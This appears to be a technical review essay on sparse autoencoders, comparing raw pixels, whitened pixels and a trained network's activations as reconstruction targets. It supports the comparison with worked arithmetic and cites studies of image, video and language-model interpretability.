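# What sparse autoencoders should reconstruct: learned features or raw inputs

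## What a sparse autoencoder is and what it can be asked to reconstruct

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network that describes each example in a dataset with a few active units and then rebuilds a set of numbers from those units. An SAE may have tens of thousands of units in total. An example can be a photograph, a sound clip, a word in a sentence or the gene activity of a cell. Researchers hope that each unit will stand for something a person can name, such as a vertical edge or a mention of dogs.

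An SAE's *reconstruction target* is the set of numbers it has to rebuild. Early SAEs rebuilt raw data, such as the pixels of an image. Many recent ones rebuild the internal activity of another, already trained network, often a large language model. The choice of target affects what the SAE's units represent and may affect how easily people can interpret them.

### The encoder, the code and the atoms

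The *encoder*, E, takes a vector x (an ordered list of numbers) and produces a *sparse code* z, usually a longer list in which nearly every entry is zero. Each entry of z is a *unit*, which much of the literature calls a "latent" or "feature". The *decoder* is linear. It has one vector per unit, called the unit's *atom*, and it multiplies each atom by its unit's activity and adds up the results. If D is the matrix whose columns are the atoms, the reconstruction is Dz. The full set of atoms is the *dictionary*. It usually has more atoms than the target has numbers because, as Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position*, a whole dataset may span a great many concepts, while a single sentence or image often contains very few.

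Training adjusts the encoder and the atoms together to make one quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

z = E(x)

loss = ‖y − Dz‖² + λS(z)

Here y is the reconstruction target. The first term is the squared error, which is the sum of the squared differences between the target and the reconstruction. S(z) penalizes codes that are not sparse, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. Papers on SAEs usually write x for both the input and the target, because an ordinary autoencoder is trained to reconstruct its input. We use separate letters so that we can consider changing one without the other.

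With an L1 penalty, S(z) is the sum of the absolute values of the units. Makhzani and Frey (2014), in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, dropped the penalty and had the encoder keep the k largest activations and set the rest to zero, a rule now known as TopK. This leaves the squared error as the only term in the loss. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used TopK to train an SAE with 16 million units on OpenAI's language model GPT-4. They object that L1 only approximates the number of active units, which is what the penalty is meant to limit, and that it pushes every active unit towards zero.

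A fixed k has its own drawback, since a crowded street presumably needs more units than a blank wall. JumpReLU gives each unit its own learned threshold, so the number of active units can vary. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule for Alibaba's Qwen3 language models. BatchTopK limits the total number of active units across a batch of examples, so individual examples can use different numbers. In the experiments of *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), some examples used a single unit and others more than 80.

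For example, let x and y both be the vector (3, 4.5), and let the SAE have three units with the atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Suppose the encoder measures how well x lines up with each atom by multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The units' values are then 3, 4.5 and 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4.5 = 5.4. TopK with k = 1 keeps only the third value and sets the others to zero. The code is (0, 0, 5.4), the reconstruction is 5.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.24, 4.32), and the squared error is 0.24² + 0.18² = 0.09.

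With an L1 penalty and λ = 0.1, the code (3, 4.5, 0), which rebuilds the target exactly, has a loss of 0 + 0.1 × 7.5 = 0.75. The one-unit code has a lower loss, 0.09 + 0.1 × 5.4 = 0.63, despite its reconstruction error. Reducing the third unit's activation from 5.4 to 5.35 lowers the loss slightly further, to 0.6275. This drop in activation is the shrinkage that Gao and colleagues object to.

If x stays the same but y becomes a vector of three numbers, (1, 0, 2), the encoder can run exactly as before, but the old atoms no longer fit because they have only two entries. If the third unit gets the new atom (0.2, 0, 0.4), the reconstruction is (1.08, 0, 2.16) and the squared error is about 0.03. Further training would change the encoder as well as the decoder, because the error signal passes back through the active units. Over many steps, the target therefore also affects which patterns in x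 the units detect. The units can only use information in x, and training favours the part of it that helps to reconstruct y.

### Which input, and which target

An SAE that encodes a language model's activations reconstructs those activations, not the text that the language model takes as input. Papers use "input" for both. He and colleagues write that the loss makes the SAE "reconstruct the input data accurately", where the data are activations inside Qwen3. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) is more precise and specifies activation vectors as opposed to the original input data. To keep the two separate, this report uses *raw input* for the data as measured, before any trained network processes them, and *learned features* for the activations of a trained network at a stated layer. The *backbone* is the frozen network that produces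 those activations.

The simplest choice of y is raw data, such as the MNIST handwritten digits that Makhzani and Frey trained on. They also trained on a million 8-by-8 patches cut from the small photographs in CIFAR-10, but first they evened out the contrast and *whitened* the patches, which removes correlations between pixels and puts all directions of variation on the same scale. The target in that case is a fixed transform of the data. A common equivalent in audio is a spectrogram, which shows how much energy a sound has at each frequency and moment. These transforms need no trained network, although whitening uses statistics of the dataset. They change which errors count as large, so a result on whitened pixels may not carry over exactly to raw pixels.

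The standard way to train an SAE on learned features is to encode a layer's activations and reconstruct the same layer, but researchers must still choose which activations to use and whether to transform them first. Gao and colleagues took activations from five-sixths of the way through GPT-4, subtracted each vector's mean and scaled it to length one before encoding it or measuring any error, so their target was a transformed version of the activations. He and colleagues trained SAEs at three places in every block of two Qwen3 models: the output of attention, which moves information between words; the output of the MLP, which processes each word position separately; and the residual stream, the running total to which both add. When they put the reconstructions back into the smaller model, the attention SAEs tended to preserve its performance less well than the other two kinds. "Learned features"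 therefore covers many possible targets, and evidence about one layer may not apply to another.

Finally, y can come from a different layer or network than x. Transcoders, an established example, encode one layer and reconstruct the output of a later one. The same loss can also be used to encode pixels and reconstruct a backbone's features, or the reverse. These mixed designs are not strictly autoencoders, but Peng and colleagues group transcoders with SAEs. Mixed designs are useful for comparing targets because an experimenter can change the target while keeping the encoder's input fixed.

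### Why activations became a target

Researchers turned to activations because they could not read trained networks one neuron at a time. Some neurons in image models respond to a single thing, such as a curve. Many others, especially in language models, are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. A neuron or unit that responds to only one concept is *monosemantic*. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) examined one explanation for polysemantic neurons, the *superposition* hypothesis, which is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction in the space of activations instead of its own neuron.

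The introductory example in *Toy Models of Superposition* has five features of unequal importance and only two dimensions to store them in. When the features are active most of the time, the trained model stores the two most important at right angles and drops the other three. At 80% sparsity (each feature is absent four times out of five), it stores four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% sparsity, it stores all five, arranged as a pentagon.

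The price is interference. In a regular pentagon a feature with strength 1 also registers as 0.31 on its two neighbours and as −0.81 on the two directions farther away. A ReLU, the function that sets negative numbers to zero, deletes the negative readings and leaves the positive ones as noise. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives the general form. If feature i has strength aᵢ and unit-length direction wᵢ, then reading along wᵢ gives

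aᵢ + Σ ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩ aⱼ, summed over all j other than i,

where ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩ measures the overlap of two directions. If few features are active at once, most terms in the sum are zero and the crowding does little harm. High-dimensional spaces also have far more room than the pentagon suggests, since the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) condenses the situation into an ordering: active features far fewer than neurons, and neurons far fewer than features.

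Elhage and colleagues called it "very unclear" what to generalise from toy models to real networks. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) has since reported that large language models show strong superposition and agree quantitatively with a toy model. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) stresses that superposition is different from polysemanticity. A neuron may mix concepts because the directions the network uses do not line up with its neurons, even when there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own.

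If an activation vector is a sum of a few directions from a large hidden set, an SAE has the right form to recover them, with atoms for the directions and units for their strengths. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet, credits the work on toy models with triggering efforts to decode superposition by dictionary learning. However, it is an assumption that an SAE will recover the concepts. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) states this as the premise that optimising reconstruction and sparsity together should yield directions that match the network's true features and correspond to meaningful concepts.

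None of this counts against raw data as a target. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) note in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* that sparse coding of natural images rests on much the same idea, that only a few of a large set of signals are present at a time. Some kinds of data also probably need something better than raw measurements more than others do. Zhang and Wang (2026) argue in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* that a patch of pixels takes part in only a few related concepts (the shape of a dog's ear, its colour, its texture), whereas the word "Socrates" in a syllogism is at once a name, a grammatical subject and a logical variable. If they are right, learned features have more to add for text than for images.

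### What counts as an interpretable unit

Peng and colleagues define a concept as a quality that words can describe and that an input may or may not have. They define an interpretable feature as one whose values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. For an SAE, this means that a short description should predict both when a unit is active and when it is silent. The second requirement is easy to neglect. Gao and colleagues cite a neuron from earlier work that responded at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "stop" scored well because it covered the active cases, though it also predicts activity in many places where the neuron is silent.

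A dictionary can be poor even if most of its units are interpretable. Zhang and Wang set five conditions: each unit covers one concept, no two units cover the same one, every concept has a unit, no unit is permanently silent, and few units are active on any one input. These are hard to meet together because with too few units, some concepts have no unit or must share one, and with too many, units duplicate one another or never activate. Across hundreds of SAEs, Zhang and Wang found that the units with the largest share of total activation were systematically less interpretable and more redundant, so a plain average over units overstates the dictionary's quality. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) shows that units from a larger SAE can add information that a smaller one lacks, and that units themselves break down into finer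 ones. Even if an SAE's units are interpretable, it therefore doesn't make sense to call them *the* units of its target.

Accurate reconstruction does not settle any of this. The usual measure is *explained variance*, or R², the share of the target's variance that the reconstruction captures. The 8,192-unit SAE in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reached 0.9978, which shows only that the code preserves most of the information in the activations. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with one active unit per example could reconstruct perfectly by giving every possible vector its own atom, but its units would have no structure.

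Researchers use four main tests of meaning:

- They inspect a unit's *top-activating examples*, the examples on which it is most active, and guess what those have in common.
- They compute an *auto-interpretability score*: one language model writes a description of the unit, and a second model, or the same one again, uses it to predict the unit's activity on further examples.
- They compute a *similarity score*, which measures how alike the top-activating examples are, often in the feature space of another trained network.
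- They *intervene*, by setting a unit to zero or adding its atom to the activations, and watch whether the backbone's behaviour changes as the description predicts.

These tests are not equally suited to all targets. A similarity score that relies on a trained network may be biased towards units that come from similar networks over units that come from pixels. Intervening on behaviour requires a backbone, which an SAE that reconstructs raw data from raw data does not have.

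### Describing a dataset and explaining a network

People train SAEs for two purposes, and a result that is good for one can be poor for the other. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, want to describe text. In their words, "we are interpreting data". They run documents from any source through one "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, and record which of the 65,536 units of its SAE become active. In one experiment they compared the answers of xAI's Grok-4 with those of nine other language models, without examining Grok-4's internals, and found that Grok-4 clarified ambiguities more often. For this kind of work, a unit is useful if it identifies something true of the data, and this can be checked without the SAE. As Peng and colleagues observe, once a concept has a name, one can label the data for it directly. An unreliable unit therefore does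 limited damage.

Explaining a network is harder, because a unit may have a clear meaning and still play no part in what the network does. Zhao therefore separately asks whether the code rebuilds the activations, whether its units make sense to people, and whether editing them changes behaviour as predicted, and regards only the last as turning a dictionary into evidence about mechanism. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) adds that activations result from a network's mechanisms and do not directly reveal them. Readable units may also depend little on the network's training, since Heap and colleagues often obtained similar auto-interpretability scores from trained language models and ones with random weights.

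Raw inputs and learned features compete as targets only when the purpose is to describe data. An SAE that encodes and reconstructs only pixels involves no other network, so it cannot explain one, and anyone who wants to explain a network has to work with its activations. When the purpose is to describe data, the backbone is an instrument. It may provide more readable units, but these are useful only to the extent that they reflect the data and not peculiarities of the backbone.

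## What squared error rewards in pixels and in learned features

Squared error measures how far a reconstruction is from its target. The choice of target therefore also sets the distance between examples, and two photographs with very different pixels may have similar features. Training favours the units that reduce the error most, whether or not they mean anything to people. Pixel distance depends heavily on brightness, large surfaces and exact position. A trained network shrinks some of these differences and enlarges others. If it enlarges the differences that people have words for, an SAE that reconstructs the network's features should have more units that people can name.

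That is the main argument for learned features. Most of it is simple arithmetic, but the last step depends on an empirical assumption that researchers dispute.

### How a unit lowers the error

Let r be the part of a target that an SAE has not yet reconstructed. Adding a unit with activation a and an atom d of length one leaves an error of ‖r − ad‖². The best activation is ⟨r, d⟩, the overlap between the atom and the missing part, and it lowers the error by ⟨r, d⟩². An L1 penalty with weight λ shrinks the best activation by λ/2, or to zero if the overlap is smaller than that. A unit's overall contribution is its average error reduction across the dataset, so squared error favors patterns that are large or common in the target over small or rare ones.

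In pixels, squared error measures how much the brightness values change. Take a grey-scale image of 100 by 100 pixels, with brightness running from 0 to 1. Brightening the whole image by 0.1 produces a squared error of 10,000 × 0.1² = 100. Removing a black bird that covers 25 pixels of a white sky produces a squared error of 25 × 1² = 25. A slight change in the light therefore counts four times as much as the presence of the bird.

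The distance also determines which examples an SAE can give the same code with little error. Two examples with the same code have the same reconstruction, so if their targets are y₁ and y₂, their squared errors add up to at least ½‖y₁ − y₂‖². A reconstruction halfway between the targets achieves this minimum.

### Two shapes on a ring

In a ring of eight pixels, shape A lights two neighbouring pixels, such as {1, 2}, and shape B lights two pixels with one between them, such as {1, 3}. Each shape can be in any of eight positions, which gives 16 images. Since every pixel is 0 or 1, the squared distance between two images is the number of pixels that differ. The table compares this distance with the distance under a feature map that encodes only the shape, as (1, 0) for A and (0, 1) for B.

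| Pair of images | Squared pixel distance | Squared distance in shape-only features |
|---|---|---|
| A and B in the same place | 2 | 2 |
| A and A moved one place | 2 | 0 |
| A and A moved four places | 4 | 0 |

In pixels, moving A by one position changes the image as much as turning it into B, and moving it to the far side of the ring changes the image twice as much. An SAE that gave A the same code in two opposite positions would have a combined error of at least 2, whereas the combined error could be as low as 1 if it gave A and B the same code in the same position.

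Now suppose the SAE can use only one active unit per image and has no bias (a constant vector added to every reconstruction). It then needs 16 atoms to reconstruct the pixels exactly, because one unit can only produce multiples of its atom and no two images are multiples of each other. Each unit has a readable meaning, something like "A at position 3", but no unit represents "A" wherever it appears.

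With two active units, eight atoms are enough, one for each pixel. Fewer would not be enough, because the 16 images span all eight dimensions. This dictionary is half the size and just as accurate, but no unit on its own indicates the shape, so a reader has to look at which two units are active together to tell A from B. The number of active units can therefore change what the units mean even when the target stays the same.

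The shape-only features need two atoms, one per shape, but they lose the position. A better feature map would encode the shape in two entries and the position in eight others. Ten atoms, with two units active at a time, could then rebuild every example exactly, using separate units for "A" and "position 3". This works because the features separate shape and position, so the two can be added together. Pixels don't allow this, because an image of A at position 3 is not the sum of an image of A and an image of position 3.

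### Why a pixel atom cannot represent a moving object

The same problem arises for any object that moves. With a linear decoder, a unit that reconstructs pixels can only add a fainter or stronger copy of one fixed picture. The best single atom for A in all eight positions is a uniform grey ring. It lowers the error on each image of A from 2 to 1.5, and does the same for B.

More generally, suppose an object appears against black in n places that do not overlap. The n images, treated as vectors, are perpendicular to one another, so a single atom can account for at most 1/n of their total squared brightness. For a ball that crosses a frame through 20 separate places, this limit is 5%. To rebuild the ball accurately, an SAE will need many atoms, each tied to a place. A more powerful encoder would not help, because even if it detected the ball everywhere, the decoder would still have no single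 picture that fits every place.

A nonlinear decoder can remove this limit, for example by drawing the shape given by one unit at the position given by another. However, the units would then no longer have atoms, since what each one adds to the picture would depend on the others. Squared error also does not require the units to separate shape from position. A sufficiently flexible decoder could reconstruct all 16 ring images perfectly from a single meaningless unit, whose activation encodes each image's number in an arbitrary order.

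When the target is learned features, the backbone has already transformed the pixels nonlinearly. If it gives a ball nearly the same features wherever the ball appears, one atom in feature space is enough to represent the ball, even with a linear decoder.

### Differences that the backbone removes

Let f be the backbone, which turns an image x into features f(x). For a small change δ in the image,

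f(x + δ) − f(x) ≈ Jδ

where J is the backbone's Jacobian, a matrix that gives the rate at which each feature changes with each pixel. The squared distance between the two feature vectors is therefore about

δᵀJᵀJδ

while the squared distance in pixels is δᵀδ.

For example, let an image have two pixels and let its only feature be three times their difference, f(x) = 3(x₁ − x₂). Then J = (3, −3). Brightening both pixels by 0.1 gives a squared pixel distance of 0.02 and a feature distance of zero. Brightening the first and darkening the second by 0.1 also gives a pixel distance of 0.02, but the squared feature distance is 0.6² = 0.36. The backbone has removed overall brightness and magnified contrast. An SAE on this feature could not lower its error at all by representing brightness. (The formula covers only small changes. For a shape that jumps across the ring, one has to compare the two feature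 vectors directly.)

Much of what J removes depends on how people chose to train the backbone. In *joint-embedding* training, researchers alter each image in two ways, such as by slightly changing its colours, and train the network to give both versions similar features. A further constraint stops it from giving every image the same features. In *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction*, Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) write the part of the loss that makes the features similar as the squared distance between the features of the two versions. When the alterations are small, this is δᵀJᵀJδ averaged over images, where δ is the difference between the versions. The backbone therefore learns to shrink the differences that its designers treated as irrelevant, and an SAE trained on its features has little to gain from representing them.

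Pixel distance and feature distance can also conflict in practice. *Self-Reconstruction Dynamics for Autoencoder Reconstruction Refinement* (2026) reports that adjusting an autoencoder's latent code to reduce pixel error improved PSNR, a standard measure of pixel accuracy, but worsened LPIPS, a distance computed from a trained network's features.

### Pixel variance and recognition

*Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2024) provides the best-known evidence that pixel error favours the *wrong* differences, which the arithmetic above does not show. Balestriero and LeCun applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a dataset varies most and ranks them by variance, to the pixels of small photographs from TinyImagenet. They then trained an image classifier on versions of the photographs that kept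 only the top or only the bottom directions. It reached 45% test accuracy with the top directions, which held 90% of the pixel variance, and 55% with the bottom directions, which held only 20%. Autoencoders also learned the top directions first and the bottom ones much more slowly. Backgrounds were part of the reason, because reconstruction and classification relied on much the same directions in images without them.

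In a second experiment, Balestriero and LeCun trained pairs of autoencoders on ten classes of ImageNet photographs. The two autoencoders in each pair were identical except that one also had to classify the images from its code. For the same reconstruction error, classification accuracy could vary from 50% to almost 90%. This is one more reason not to judge an SAE by explained variance alone.

They also prove that, when the decoder is linear, their analysis of fully linear models extends to any sufficiently powerful encoder. SAEs have linear decoders, but I would be cautious about applying the theorem to them directly, because it concerns a code without a sparsity rule. A narrow code of that kind reconstructs best by covering the highest-variance directions. An SAE can use different atoms for different images, so it need not confine itself to those directions. It probably still favors high-variance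 patterns when few units may be active.

Ramesh, Bisulco and colleagues (2024), in *Many Perception Tasks are Highly Redundant Functions of their Input Data*, accept these numbers but not the interpretation. They object that defining the "bottom" of the ranking by its share of variance makes it enormous. In the CIFAR-10 photographs, five of the 3,072 directions hold 90% of the variance, so a bottom subspace with a sizeable share of the variance has to include nearly all the directions. When they compared PCA bands containing equal numbers of directions, the top band was the most informative, but the last band still gave 20% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%. On ImageNet, a network trained only on a band of fine detail classified about 65% of the images correctly, although people could not recognise the images from that band.

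I find this objection convincing, so I don't think a pixel SAE necessarily loses the information needed for recognition by concentrating on high-variance directions. However, the classifiers in both papers are deep networks, which can combine faint evidence from thousands of pixels. Their success does not imply that a single unit would represent the class.

Handwriting gives the opposite result to TinyImagenet. Garrido-Munoz and Calvo-Zaragoza (2026), in *Handwritten Text Recognition Lives in the High-Pixel Variance Subspace*, repeated the projection test on six collections of handwritten lines in five languages. The top directions kept the text legible, and a recogniser trained on them performed nearly as well as one trained on full images. When trained on the bottom directions, the recogniser's error stayed near the maximum, however much variance those directions held. This makes sense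 because almost all the variation in a line of handwriting is between ink and paper, and the ink forms the text.

Van Assel and colleagues offer a way to reconcile these findings, using linear models of data that contain useful features and irrelevant noise. Joint embedding and reconstruction can both learn to ignore the noise if the alterations used in training resemble it closely enough, and more data cannot make up for alterations that do not. Reconstruction needs less resemblance than joint embedding when the noise is weak, but more when it is strong. Their tests on deep networks are consistent with this. When they increased the pixelation, noise or blur in ImageNet photographs from the mildest to the most severe level, classifier accuracy fell by an average of 25.1% on features from MAE, which reconstructs missing pixels, and by 10.5% and 12.4% on features from the joint-embedding networks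 DINO and BYOL. The networks differ in more than their training target (BYOL also has a different architecture), so the target may not explain the whole gap.

A deep network trained on a pixel target can still learn strong features. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training*, trained Pixio to reconstruct hidden parts of two billion web images. Its features matched or outperformed those of DINOv3, a leading network trained in feature space, at similar scale on tasks such as depth estimation, 3D reconstruction and robot learning. Bizeul and Vogt (2025), in *From Pixels to Components*, improved classification by hiding principal components instead of square patches, while still training the network to reconstruct image data. The input a network receives during training therefore matters, as well as the target it reconstructs. Both methods rely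 on making the network infer missing content, which an ordinary SAE doesn't have to do because it receives the whole input.

### Mismatches in learned features

Squared error still favors high-variance directions when the target is features instead of pixels. If one multiplies a feature by 10 and divides the weights applied to it by 10, the backbone's outputs stay the same, but errors in that feature count 100 times as much in the SAE's loss. Scale alone can therefore determine which features the SAE's units represent. Whitening the features would remove this effect but could magnify noise in directions that hardly vary.

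*Suppressing Non-Semantic Noise in Masked Image Modeling Representations* (2026) found that in networks trained to fill in hidden parts of images, several leading principal components of the features mainly encode where a patch lies in the image rather than what it contains. An SAE trained on these features would presumably use some of its units to encode patch position, much as a pixel SAE uses some to encode brightness.

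SAEs can also only find concepts arranged in certain ways. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) work out where in the target space a unit can be active. For a ReLU or JumpReLU unit, this region is a *half-space*, everything on one side of a flat boundary. Such a unit can match a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from all the others. Uniformly black, grey and white images lie on a straight line in pixel space with grey in the middle, so no half-space contains grey alone. Whether a TopK unit is active depends on the other units' activations, which gives TopK regions more flexible shapes. TopK suits concepts that differ in direction, but its fixed k is appropriate only if they all need the same number of units.

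Hindupur and colleagues tested this first on artificial clusters of points that stood in for concepts. They scored units by F1, which is 1 for a unit with no false alarms and no misses. The best ReLU and JumpReLU units scored 1 on a cluster that a flat boundary could separate and at most 0.5 on one that it could not. In another test, the clusters had between 6 and 126 dimensions, and TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the cluster's dimension. They also designed SpaDE, an SAE that activates units according to the input's distance from learned prototypes. On features from DINOv2, an image network, SpaDE had the most monosemantic units across ten classes of photographs. This result does not show that SpaDE is the best choice in general, because they built it to handle the two difficulties they were testing and studied only concepts that exclude one another.

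The finding complicates comparisons between targets. If a TopK SAE finds more readable units in features than in pixels, the features may be richer in concepts, or they may be arranged in a way that suits TopK. To tell these explanations apart, one would need to try several kinds of SAE on both targets.

Features may also omit or obscure what a reader wants to see. In the ring example, no SAE could recover position from the shape-only features. Garrido-Munoz and Calvo-Zaragoza found a milder case when they compared six ways of pretraining the same image encoder on real handwriting. They froze each encoder and trained a small network to read its features as a sequence. The average character error rate was 5.5% with MAE, compared with 10.6% with V-JEPA-2 and 14.7% with I-JEPA, which both learn to predict the features of hidden regions instead of their pixels.

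The gap grew when a single linear layer replaced the sequence reader and had to identify characters from the features at one position. MAE's error rose by 5.7 percentage points and I-JEPA's by 39. I-JEPA's features evidently still held much of the text, but not in a form that a linear layer could read one position at a time. The linear test is more relevant to SAEs, because a typical SAE encoder is also a single layer applied to one position at a time. These results come from one run per experiment and cover only Latin scripts, but they suggest that an SAE meant to learn units for individual letters would do better with features from a pixel-trained backbone, or perhaps with the pixels themselves.

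## Units learned from raw images and raw video

Sparse coding of images began as a theory of vision. Simple cells, which are neurons in the primary visual cortex of mammals, respond to edges and bars of a certain tilt and width in one small part of the visual field. To explain these responses, Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, trained a dictionary to reconstruct patches of photographs from a few active units. The vast majority of its atoms came to resemble what simple cells respond to. Olshausen and Field used no labels or backbone, and trained on only ten photographs of natural scenery in the American northwest.

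Single-layer dictionaries rarely learn features more complex than edges. A much deeper sparse autoencoder, trained on frames from YouTube videos, learned a unit that responded to faces, but its upper layers apparently did not reconstruct pixels.

### Edges from ten photographs

Olshausen and Field minimised squared error plus a sparsity penalty over patches of 16 by 16 pixels, using 192 atoms. They tried three penalties on a unit's activation z: |z|, log(1 + z²) and −exp(−z²). For the same sum of squared activations, all three are lower when activity is concentrated in a few units. With the logarithm, for example, two units at 1 give a total penalty of 2 log 2 ≈ 1.39, while one unit at √2 gives log 3 ≈ 1.10. The three penalties produced similar atoms.

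An optimiser took the place of an encoder network, searching for the code with the lowest loss for each patch. After every 100 patches, the atoms changed slightly to reduce the remaining error. The dictionary settled after about 4,000 of these updates, with a squared error equal to 10% of the images' variance.

The edges depend as much on the sparsity penalty as on the target. PCA also minimises squared error on pixels, but without that penalty, and its components spread across the whole patch. Olshausen and Field found that PCA produced identical-looking components from random noise with the same balance of coarse and fine detail as photographs. PCA uses only the correlations between pairs of pixels, which are not enough to pick out an edge.

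To test whether the method finds edges in any data, Olshausen and Field ran it on artificial images built from known ingredients: isolated pixels, stripes that filled the patch, and small striped blobs. In each case the learned atoms matched the ingredients, so the edges learned from photographs reflect something about photographs.

A pixel atom is itself a picture, so a reader can often see what a unit represents without collecting top-activating examples or asking a language model for a description. However, the picture does not fully determine when the unit is active. Olshausen and Field (1997), in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, explain that when atoms overlap, a sparse code uses only those needed to represent the input. In the first section's three-unit example, the first unit was silent for much the same reason, although its atom overlapped with the target. A description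 based on the atom alone, such as "steep edge near the top left", will therefore wrongly predict activity in some patches.

### What whitening changes

Olshausen and Field did not reconstruct untouched pixels. They first whitened the photographs with a filter that multiplies the strength of a pattern with f cycles across the picture by

R(f) = f · exp(−(f/200)⁴)

Coarse patterns hold most of the variance in natural scenes, so squared error gives them too much weight. The filter corrects this by amplifying fine detail up to about 140 cycles. It then tapers off, which removes artefacts of the square pixel grid.

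This filtering changes the distance between images considerably. An error with 100 cycles across the picture now counts about 88 times as much as one with 10 cycles that was equally strong in the original photograph. Uniform brightening has zero cycles, so it no longer counts. In the earlier example of a brightened image and a missing bird, only the missing bird would contribute to the error.

If we write the filter as a matrix R, the squared distance that corresponds to a change δ in the image is

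δᵀRᵀRδ

This has the same form as the distance δᵀJᵀJδ in a backbone's features, so a fixed filter can do part of what a backbone does. But a backbone's J can vary from image to image, while R is always the same. When an object moves, its filtered image moves with it, and the filtered images for the two positions remain as far apart as before. Whitening removes the excessive weight on brightness, but a dictionary will still need separate atoms for an object in different places.

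Any comparison between pixels and learned features should include whitened pixels. Otherwise, an apparent advantage of the backbone may come partly from a rescaling that needs no trained network.

### More atoms and more copies

In *Probabilistic framework for the adaptation and comparison of image codes*, Lewicki and Olshausen (1999) trained two dictionaries on patches of 12 by 12 pixels from the same whitened photographs. One had 144 atoms, one per pixel, and the other had twice as many. They fitted a Gabor function, a striped pattern that fades with distance from its centre, to each atom to measure the atom's position, tilt and scale.

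Nearly all the atoms had this striped form. The larger dictionary used much of its extra capacity to cover the positions, tilts and scales of the same kind of edge more densely. This helps compression, but it gives a reader more units to inspect without a corresponding gain in concepts.

*Bilinear sparse coding for invariant vision* (Grimes and Rao, 2005) reduced the duplication by learning features and their transformations separately. The model can shift a feature learned in one place to another, which reduces the need to relearn it at each position. The drawback, as with other nonlinear decoders, is that its units have no fixed atoms.

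Pixel dictionaries may also use some atoms to represent noise. The weakest atoms Lewicki and Olshausen found looked like checkerboards, which they thought might capture faint noise in the images.

This fidelity to pixels has practical uses. Lewicki and Olshausen used their dictionaries to remove noise from images and fill in missing pixels, with better results than traditional techniques. Errors are also easy to inspect, because subtracting the reconstruction from the image leaves another image. If that image contains the outline of a bird, the code has missed part of the bird. An error in learned features is a list of numbers, so finding out what is missing takes another method.

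### Line segments from charts

In *The Interpretable Dictionary in Sparse Coding*, Kim, Onweller and colleagues (2020) set out to show that a pixel dictionary is easier to interpret than an ordinary neural network. They trained both on 1,000 images of charts, such as line graphs and bar graphs. The sparse dictionary had 128 atoms of 16 by 16 pixels. The neural network was a convolutional autoencoder, which slides its filters across the image, and it had 128 filters of the same size.

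In the sparse model, units compete to represent the image. A unit gains activation when its atom matches the image, and once it passes a threshold, it suppresses other units in proportion to how much their atoms overlap with its own. On one patch of a chart, only 5 of the 128 units remained active, whereas all 128 of the autoencoder's filters responded. The autoencoder learned recognisable filters only after Kim and colleagues added noise to its input and trained it to remove the noise. Even then, its filters for a red line and a blue line responded in nearly the same places.

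Across all the charts, the average cross-correlation between activation maps was 29.54 for sparse coding and 420.80 for the autoencoder, after adjustment for differences in scale. Part of that gap follows from having so many units at zero. Cross-correlation also measures redundancy, and Kim and colleagues judged the atoms' meaning by eye, reporting no test of whether people could predict when a unit would be active.

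Both models reconstruct pixels, so the experiment supports sparsity and competition but doesn't test the choice of reconstruction target. Using charts probably helped too, because a line segment in a line graph is one of the things the designer meant the reader to see, while in a photograph it is usually a fragment of something else. Handwriting has a similar advantage over photographs.

### Moving edges

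An atom for video is a short clip. Olshausen (2003), in *Learning Sparse, Overcomplete Representations of Time-Varying Natural Images*, trained a dictionary of such clips on natural movies. He describes the atoms as "space-time inseparable", which means that the pattern in each one changes over time rather than just brightening and fading. The atoms resemble the responses of simple cells that are selective for motion. *Emergence of Movement Sensitive Neurons' Properties by Learning a Sparse Code* also reports atoms for movement in particular directions at particular speeds.

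These atoms are still readable, but each now has a direction and speed as well as a place and tilt, so the number of possible copies grows. Olshausen's code is also spike-like, in that its units become active at isolated moments, so they lack the temporal coherence one would want from a unit for an object that stays in view.

Sparse coding searches for the best code for each clip, while an SAE usually computes its code in one pass. Simple one-pass methods have done poorly on video. *Learning to encode motion using spatio-temporal synchrony* (Konda, Memisevic and Michalski, 2013) suggests that this is because of how these encoders combine evidence from successive frames.

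Suppose a unit meant to detect a certain movement between two frames has a filter w₁ for the first frame and a filter w₂ for the second, where w₂ is w₁ after the movement. If the second frame is the first one after that movement, both filters give the same response. This holds for any transformation that preserves lengths and angles, including movements that only rearrange pixels. The unit therefore has to detect that the two responses agree, but a standard encoder can only add them and apply a threshold.

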